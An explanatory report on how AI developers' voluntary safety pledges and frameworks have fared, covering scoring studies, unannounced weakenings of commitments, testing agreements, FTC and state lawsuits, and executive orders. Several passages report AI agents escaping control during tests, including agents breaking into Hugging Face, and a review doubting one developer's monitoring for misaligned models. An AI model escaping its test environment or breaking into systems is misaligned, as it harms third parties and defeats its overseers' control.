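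The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better, which would make the gap weak evidence that those companies tried harder.

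Scores also varied greatly between commitments. Watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, but companies that make no audio or images passed without doing anything. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, which is 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results section. The figures differ because the study gives Palantir a score of zero in one place and 100% in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

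A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Most of the commitments never required companies to publish what they did, and companies have a good reason not to describe in detail how they guard model weights, since this could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company met every indicator on weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without harm.

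High scores are hard to interpret too. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also do this to market their models. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because of a partnership with the charity Thorn, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The scoring method partly explains this pattern, because membership was the main way to earn one of the points for sharing information.

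The study is therefore better evidence about the pledge than about the companies. Two careful readers with the same instructions disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were ambiguously worded. Nobody was assigned to monitor compliance, and companies that claimed success sometimes counted things that Wang and colleagues did not. Salesforce, for example, counted a program that pays outsiders to report bugs, but did not specify whether the program covered its AI systems. The researchers recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require a public report, perhaps after six months. The 2026 accord has much the same weakness, because it does not define "robust" controls.

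### How safety frameworks have changed

A safety framework should be easier to judge, because the company has written down what it will do and when. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

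The researchers admit that this is a demanding test for a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. A typical developer could therefore triple its score using only commitments that some rival has already made.

The low marks come largely from vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe". Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. This wording commits a company to very little, and outsiders can hardly tell whether it has kept its promise. Seven of the 12 frameworks also scored zero on internal audit, a gap that the second layer of the 2026 accord would fill if companies acted on it.

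Companies also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of all 12 frameworks and compared consecutive versions from the seven developers that had revised theirs. He recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved each commitment in the older version. He counted only substantive changes, such as a different threshold or "may" in place of "will". He then checked whether the company had disclosed each change in its own announcement or list of changes.

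Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where companies published some account of a revision, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the changes from it, and 30% were not mentioned even in general terms. Companies were less open about weakened commitments (70% not clearly identified) than about strengthened ones (52%).

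| Framework | Change | Did the company point it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | Removed its commitment to pause alone, and separated its own commitments from recommendations for the industry | Yes, at length |
| OpenAI, first version to second | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones | Yes |
| OpenAI, first version to second | Turned a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" into a discretionary clause | No |
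| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Dropped the example of a doubled rate of progress from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened" |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Weakened a commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards | It published no account of the revision |

The 75% figure leaves out commitments that are entirely new. There were 173 of those, a third of them in a single revision by Meta. Together with the strengthened commitments, they come to about 250, slightly more than the 230 that were weakened or removed. But a promise to stop training a dangerous model probably matters more than several new promises about procedure, so neither comparison shows whether the frameworks have become weaker overall.

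There is also some doubt about the coding, because language models did much of it and all of the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models' codes differed most on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only partly. They were much more consistent on which changes were weakenings, so the finding about weakenings is more reliable. Zhu also cautions that an unannounced change is not evidence of an intent to hide it.

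Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July and graded nine companies with the help of an expert panel. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a B- for its safety framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify the safety of any particular model, since they mix technical assessments with matters such as governance and transparency.

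A company that loosens a promise before it comes due hasn't broken it, but the effect on the public can be the same, because the protection is gone when a dangerous model arrives. Competition probably explains much of the loosening. A developer that pauses alone falls behind rivals who may be less careful, and OpenAI's clause about rivals' safeguards addresses that worry. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', they could all lower their standards together.

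### Looking inside a company

All of these studies rely mainly on what companies make public, so they may underrate a company that does good work without describing it and overrate one that describes work it does badly. Checking how well a company does the work requires examining its internal practices.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out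 misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one review of one company, but it casts doubt on the scorecards. Anthropic ranks first in the Future of Life Institute's index and in the comparison of frameworks, and second in the study of the 2023 commitments. If public evidence makes even the company that discloses the most look better than it is, a high score for disclosure is weak evidence of good practice. It also counts in Anthropic's favor that it gave METR the access needed for such a review.

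Leaks can reveal conduct that a score based on published documents would miss. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored its own staff's concerns about model cybersecurity months earlier. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Before the break-in, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already called the stated commitments of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI "an unreliable proxy" for what the companies do.

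### Cases where pledges changed conduct

The clearest effect of any joint pledge is that more developers now have safety frameworks, up from three before the Seoul summit to 12. The timing suggests that the pledge was at least part of the reason. xAI, for example, published its first draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The frameworks also gave legislators something to build on when California and the EU began to require such frameworks.

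The 2023 commitments probably had some effect on how companies share information. The signatories promised to set up or join a forum for safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum the same month. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to their models. Wang and colleagues found evidence of sharing non-public information with the government for only these two of the 16 companies, though all 16 had made the same pledge. It is not known whether the two would have done so without it.

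Cases in which a promise changed the release of a model are harder to find. The best known is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework required these safeguards for models above a certain threshold of capability. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it hadn't established that the model was above the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. As its supporters had hoped, the if-then rule required the company to pay for safeguards before anyone had proved the danger.

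That was a promise to add protection to a product, which is easier to keep than a promise to stop. In 2026 Anthropic removed from the same framework its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. In November it delayed a training run, although no promise required it to. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision therefore seems to have rested on the company's own judgment of its security and alignment work, and the company remains free to judge differently next time.

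## How technical standards and company promises gain legal force

Company pledges and technical standards carry no penalties themselves, but other laws can penalize a company that breaks them. A legislature can write a standard into a statute, a government buyer can put it into a contract, and officials can treat a broken promise as deception of customers. California and Florida are now making deception claims against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

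### How standards bodies write AI standards

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for comments, published two drafts, held workshops, and released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. By NIST's count, more than 240 organizations contributed. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* points out that this kind of process has the advantage of letting companies help write the rules they will live under instead of fighting them.

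The framework has four parts, which NIST calls functions. A bank that wants to use an AI model to answer customers' questions might apply them like this:

- **Govern:** The bank decides who is responsible for the model's risks and who can overrule them.
- **Map:** It works out where it will use the model, who could be harmed and how.
- **Measure:** It tests the model for those harms and keeps testing after launch.
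- **Manage:** It decides which risks to reduce, which to accept, and whether to use the model at all.

NIST lists 72 desirable outcomes under these functions but sets no pass mark. For example, one outcome is that the risk remaining after safeguards does not exceed the organization's risk tolerance, which the organization sets itself.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including confident false statements and assistance with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to reduce them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the profile, which stayed available after President Trump revoked the order.

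The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. National standards bodies send experts to a joint committee, which writes a draft, and the national bodies then vote on it. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

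NIST's framework consists of suggestions, while ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check. To conform, a company must have an AI policy, assess risks, assess effects on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. Independent firms, rather than ISO itself, certify companies, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

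A certificate is evidence of how a company manages its work, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous its models are. The standard does not limit what models can do, so a company with orderly procedures could be certified while training a model that helps people build weapons.

### What the testing agreements require

NIST tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, people expected the center to shift its focus from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

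CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. All five companies have therefore agreed to some form of government testing.

The new agreements provide for government tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help testers because a model's refusals can hide its abilities. If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester still cannot tell whether the model is able to do so. Supplying these versions appears to be optional, since developers "may" do so.

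The published descriptions of the agreements mention no duty to delay a release until CAISI finishes testing, to fix the problems it finds, or to publish the results. They also mention no penalty for a company that stops cooperating, and they don't commit CAISI to testing every model. As described, the agreements are much closer to a signed pledge than to a legal duty to give access. They depend on an agency whose leadership can change quickly. Axios reports that Chris Fall became CAISI's director after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

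### From a voluntary standard to a legal duty

The most direct way to make a standard binding is to put it into law. US federal agencies often do this by naming a standard in a regulation, which gives the standard the same force as if the agency had written it. The agency has to name a particular edition, so when the standards body updates the standard, the old edition remains law until the agency amends its rule. AI developers could then be left running tests designed for much weaker models.

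In AI laws, legislators have mostly referred to standards more loosely. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, in its original form, required companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring to have a reasonable risk management program, and named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to what is reasonable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A developer could probably comply while making little use of the standards.

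A statute can also reward companies for following a standard. It can presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the law, unless someone shows otherwise. The EU's AI Act does this for official European standards, and developers can also use its code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Or a statute can create a safe harbor, which protects a company from some kinds of liability if it follows the standard, though the company may have to prove that it did so. Ohio has had a safe harbor for cybersecurity since 2018. If hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue, a company can defend itself by proving that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

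Texas applied this idea to AI in a statute that took effect in January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Referring to the latest version keeps the law current, but it also means that NIST, a federal agency, can change the terms of a state defense by revising its profile. Politics can affect those revisions. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's main framework.

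Safe harbors give companies a reason to adopt a standard, but the public benefits only if the standard reduces the danger. This is a serious weakness of safe harbors for frontier AI, because NIST's documents and ISO/IEC 42001 let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

Government buyers can go further, since they can refuse to buy from a company that rejects their terms. NIST's standard for protecting sensitive government information binds defense contractors because the Defense Department writes it into their contracts. A contractor that falsely claims to comply risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. A similar clause could require AI developers to allow outside tests, but a developer that didn't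 want government business could still refuse.

Insurers have a similar influence. In 1894 an engineer working with fire insurers founded what became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Many insurers now expect companies to use basic protections such as two-step logins before they will cover cyberattacks. Pressure from insurers probably works better on companies that use AI than on those that develop frontier models. An insurer can price the risk of a faulty customer-service assistant from past claims, but it has no such record for a catastrophe and couldn't cover the losses from a large enough one.

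A standard can also matter in court when no statute or contract mentions it. Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts generally accept industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but they aren't bound by them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. Their owner hadn't supplied working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Most other tug owners didn't supply radios either, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that skipped a test couldn't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

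### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Suppose the fictional developer Tamarisk states on its website that independent experts test every frontier model before release. A rival gets ahead, so Tamarisk skips the tests and releases its next model with the statement still online. A case against it would go roughly like this:

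1. **The FTC investigates.** It sends Tamarisk a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for its test records, internal messages and marketing materials.
2. **It identifies a claim that can be false.** "Independent experts test every frontier model" is specific enough. "We take safety seriously" probably isn't, because courts tend to dismiss such statements as ordinary boasting.
3. **It shows that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers.** This is easy here, because customers could read the statement after Tamarisk had skipped the tests. The FTC doesn't have to prove that Tamarisk meant to deceive anyone.
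4. **It shows that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices.** The FTC presumes this for express claims, but Tamarisk can dispute it.
5. **The commissioners vote to bring a complaint.** Many companies settle at this point and accept an order, often for 20 years. It forbids further false claims and may require a testing program with outside assessors.
6. **The FTC enforces the order.** If Tamarisk violates it, a court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

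A company's promise to test its models becomes binding only if an FTC order requires a testing program. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under section 5, so the process is slow, but the penalty for violating an order can be large. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over claims that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

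Materiality is probably the hardest part of the case against Tamarisk. A hospital choosing a model might care a great deal whether outsiders had tested it, but a student using a chatbot for homework may never have heard of tests for biological weapons. Customers may also not have known about a promise made to government officials.

If Tamarisk sincerely promised in January to test its next model, then changed its mind in June and announced this before the release, it would have a good defense to a deception claim. Changing the promise without announcing it would be riskier, so Zhu's finding that developers often leave changes to their safety frameworks out of their announcements is legally significant. In either case, deception law mainly requires Tamarisk to tell the truth about its tests, and it can usually comply by deleting the promise.

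The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without pointing to any promise. It must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. State consumer protection laws prohibit many of the same practices, and some allow penalties for a first violation.

### The federal investigation and the state lawsuits

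The FTC began its current investigation in the summer of 2026, after the break-ins by AI agents during tests. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC sent each company 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

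The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI also asked for the company's public statements about its products' abilities and risks, and for any research on how consumers understood the products.

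The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its public share offering to investors. Anthropic had warned those investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the FTC's focus appears to confirm this. The agency says it has also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies, so the evidence of special treatment is incomplete. But an agency with broad powers can pressure a company long before it proves anything. As of early December, the investigation had led to no public complaint.

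In August, a coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, demanded transparency from OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it was failing to follow its own internal policies. Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack.

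Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

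Under its Unfair Competition Law, California accuses OpenAI of unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, which include misleading the public. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so OpenAI could lose on it even if the court found none of its statements deceptive.

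California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and small penalties can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

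Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, mainly over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Breckenridge (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, that the case had moved to federal court and that the state had sought to return it to state court.

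By 28 September Florida was back in the county court, requesting a temporary injunction that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, to keep minors off ChatGPT, and to stop the company from misrepresenting the product's safety, reliability and accuracy. The request about new models goes much further than an ordinary deception remedy. If the court granted it, a consumer protection suit would impose something close to a licensing condition on one company.

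Neither state had won a judgment by early December. The two complaints show that promises attract lawsuits because officials can read them without the company's help. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and relies on "information and belief" for everything else. To show that a company broke a promise, however, officials need its records, and California says OpenAI has handed over very little.

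### Whether legal exposure makes companies promise less

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, its lawyers have a reason to recommend silence. Customers and researchers would learn less about how the company handles risk, and its staff would lose a public commitment they could hold it to. In its motion, for example, Florida cites OpenAI's public support for restraint as a reason to grant the injunction, saying that the defendants "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Executives who read that may be more careful about calling for a slowdown.

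An older California case gives the objection some support. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The plaintiff sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which California is now using against OpenAI. Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report. But it settled the case in 2003 and resumed reporting in 2005, when it also published a list of its suppliers' factories.

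Recent events suggest that AI developers still make promises when they face legal risk. OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after Florida filed its motion, and both OpenAI and Anthropic announced further steps in November while the FTC was investigating them. This is fairly weak evidence, because political pressure may have outweighed the legal risk. The accord's wording is also cautious, so legal risk may do more to make promises vaguer than to reduce their number. But developers' safety frameworks were already vague before these suits began, so the suits can't be the only cause.

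The loss also depends on which promises disappear. If a company drops a promise that it never intended to keep, the public loses little, and customers are less likely to rely on protection that doesn't exist. The public would lose more if a company dropped an ambitious promise that it meant to keep but might have missed. Courts have some ways to protect such promises. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a case about a customer who slipped on a puddle, Indiana's Supreme Court held that a store's own manual does not set the legal standard of care. It reasoned that the law shouldn't discourage a company from adopting rules stricter than ordinary care requires.

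Legislators can also require companies to make public commitments. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, though they can still promise little in them. It also bans materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

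## What an executive order can require and how long it lasts

A president who wants to bind AI developers without waiting for Congress has to rely on existing law, as do the states suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. An executive order instructs federal officials, so it can bind a company only if one of those officials already has legal power over that company.

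President Biden's Order 14110, signed in October 2023, made developers report on their largest models. President Trump's Order 14409, signed in June 2026, only invites developers to let the government examine their models before release.

### Where an order gets its force

Suppose the president orders the Secretary of Commerce to obtain the results of Tamarisk's safety tests. The Secretary has to try, because the president can dismiss a Secretary who refuses. But Tamarisk can refuse unless a statute lets the Secretary demand the results or Tamarisk has agreed in a contract to hand them over.

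*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on these limits. During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would stop steel production, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to issue the order. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 did allow the government to take some property, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. President Biden later used another part of that act for AI.

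Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. In his view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. An order requiring a license for every frontier model would probably fail this test, because no statute sets up a licensing scheme and the order would control private companies' business inside the country, as Truman's did.

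A president does have several existing powers over AI companies. Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act for developers and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for cloud companies. The second act lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A president can also decide what the government buys. According to the White House, President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that prevents federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

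Agencies must also stay within the statutes they act under, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court made it harder for them to defend broad readings of old statutes. A federal agency had required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the fishing statute did not clearly allow this. Under the 1984 precedent *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find that Congress gave an agency wide discretion.

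Most federal statutes relevant to AI are decades old, and an agency that applies one of them to frontier models now has less protection if a developer sues. A voluntary scheme avoids most of this risk because the government needs little legal authority to ask for something. A president may therefore choose one because it is the most that existing law clearly supports, even if a compulsory scheme would work better.

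### What Order 14110 made developers report

Most of Order 14110 gave tasks to federal agencies. Section 4.2 was the main part that bound developers (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. These were general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

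Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied above these thresholds:

- 10²⁶ operations to train a model.
- 10²³ operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.
- For computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections.

A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. Officials could thus use the cluster rule to learn who was able to train a very large model, even if nobody had announced one. The threshold for biological models was lower because of concern that a fairly small model could help design a pathogen.

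Developers had to report their current and planned training and how they protected that training from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and models that could copy themselves.

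Before NIST's guidance, section 4.2 covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons apparently had nothing to report on that subject. This is narrower than the account given by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, which describes the section as imposing both testing and reporting requirements. The section also did not let Commerce stop a release.

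### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reports

Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) noted that the order applied a 73-year-old national security law to a new industry. The legal chain from that law to a developer had these steps:

1. Congress authorized the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to carry out the Defense Production Act. The act says that this includes studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.
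2. An order from 2012 passed this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.
3. Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to use the power on AI developers.
4. The bureau demanded the information from particular companies.
5. A company that willfully refused could face a fine of up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible could face up to a year in prison.

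In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and that general-purpose models could make these products much better. The government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models and whether the military could rely on them. The bureau said test results mattered because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people by accident, and because the results would show what an enemy might do with a similar model.

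The argument for the rule relies on the act's very broad text, which lets the president decide "in his discretion" what information is necessary or appropriate and defines national defense to include homeland security. The bureau has also long used the same power to survey other industries.

The argument against the order's reporting requirement is that the government was using a law about military supply to supervise the safety of a consumer technology. The Mercatus Center points out that wider worries, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, drove the order. A developer could have added that officials learn little about industrial capacity from testing whether a chatbot can copy itself. An open-ended duty to report every quarter also looks more like regulation than a study.

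No court decided the question before the order was revoked. The reporting duty would probably have survived at least in part, because Congress had given an explicit power to collect information and several of the required facts, such as the location of large clusters, clearly concern industrial capacity. *Loper Bright* would have made the outcome less certain, since judges would have given less weight to the bureau's reading of the law. The same power could not have supported a ban on releasing dangerous models, because it covers only the collection of information.

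### How far agencies carried out Order 14110

The Bureau of Industry and Security met the 90-day deadline, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That October, Biden's White House reported that companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters. It also announced that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than 100 of them.

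The bureau estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the order's compute threshold. The duty was therefore mostly a way to learn about models that did not yet exist. Its value is hard to judge because the public never saw the reports, which the act makes confidential.

The survey collected information only once, so the bureau proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any new large cluster, planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The bureau expected the rule to take companies a combined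 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, that would be about 330 hours each, a small burden for a company that can afford such a model.

The bureau never finalized the rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists as a proposal. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, about three months before the change of president. A final rule would not have made the duty permanent, but the new administration would have had to do more work to remove it.

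In the order, Biden instructed his own departments to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids. But he only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies, whose leaders he could not freely dismiss, to consider doing the same.

### What ended when President Trump revoked it

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. He did so through Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Because Biden had issued Order 14110 on his own authority, Trump could revoke it without giving reasons specific to AI, consulting developers or waiting for comments.

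Canceling an order does not automatically undo what agencies did because of it, so Trump signed Order 14179 three days later. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required his advisers to review all actions taken under Order 14110 and find those that might conflict with a policy of enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, but only in ways "consistent with applicable law". Where they could not do so at once, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

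The words "consistent with applicable law" are there because some actions had their own legal basis. What survived depended mainly on that basis:

| Item | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Order 14110's instruction to use the Defense Production Act | The program ended, and the quarterly rule never took effect |
| The power to demand such reports | The Defense Production Act itself | The revocation did not affect it |
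| NIST's profile for generative AI | NIST's general role in publishing guidance | It stayed available |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements between a federal institute and the companies | They continued, and the government later renegotiated them |
| Instructions on how agencies use and buy AI | Memoranda from the White House budget office | The office had 60 days to revise them |
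| Biden's Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | A separate executive order | It stayed in force until Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 |
| Export controls on advanced chips and model weights | A regulation under export control law | The regulation was still on the books in March 2026, though Commerce had stopped enforcing it |

The reporting duty was the most demanding part of Biden's policy for developers but among the easiest to end. The voluntary agreements and guidance outlasted it because both sides still found them useful. A compulsory rule that depends on a single president's order can therefore be less durable than a voluntary one.

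The Defense Production Act still provides the power behind the reporting duty, so a future president could order Commerce to collect the reports again. In March 2026, Trump adjusted how departments share the act's powers (*Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Congress can take the power away, however, and most of the act expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

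The export controls show how much longer a regulation can last. Commerce published them on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that they limited chip exports and were the first US controls on exporting the weights of models above a compute threshold. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the controls and not enforce them in the meantime. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that Commerce sent a final rule rescinding parts of the controls for White House review in February 2026, but withdrew it two weeks later. Companies could ignore the controls in practice, but only while officials kept to their decision not to enforce them.

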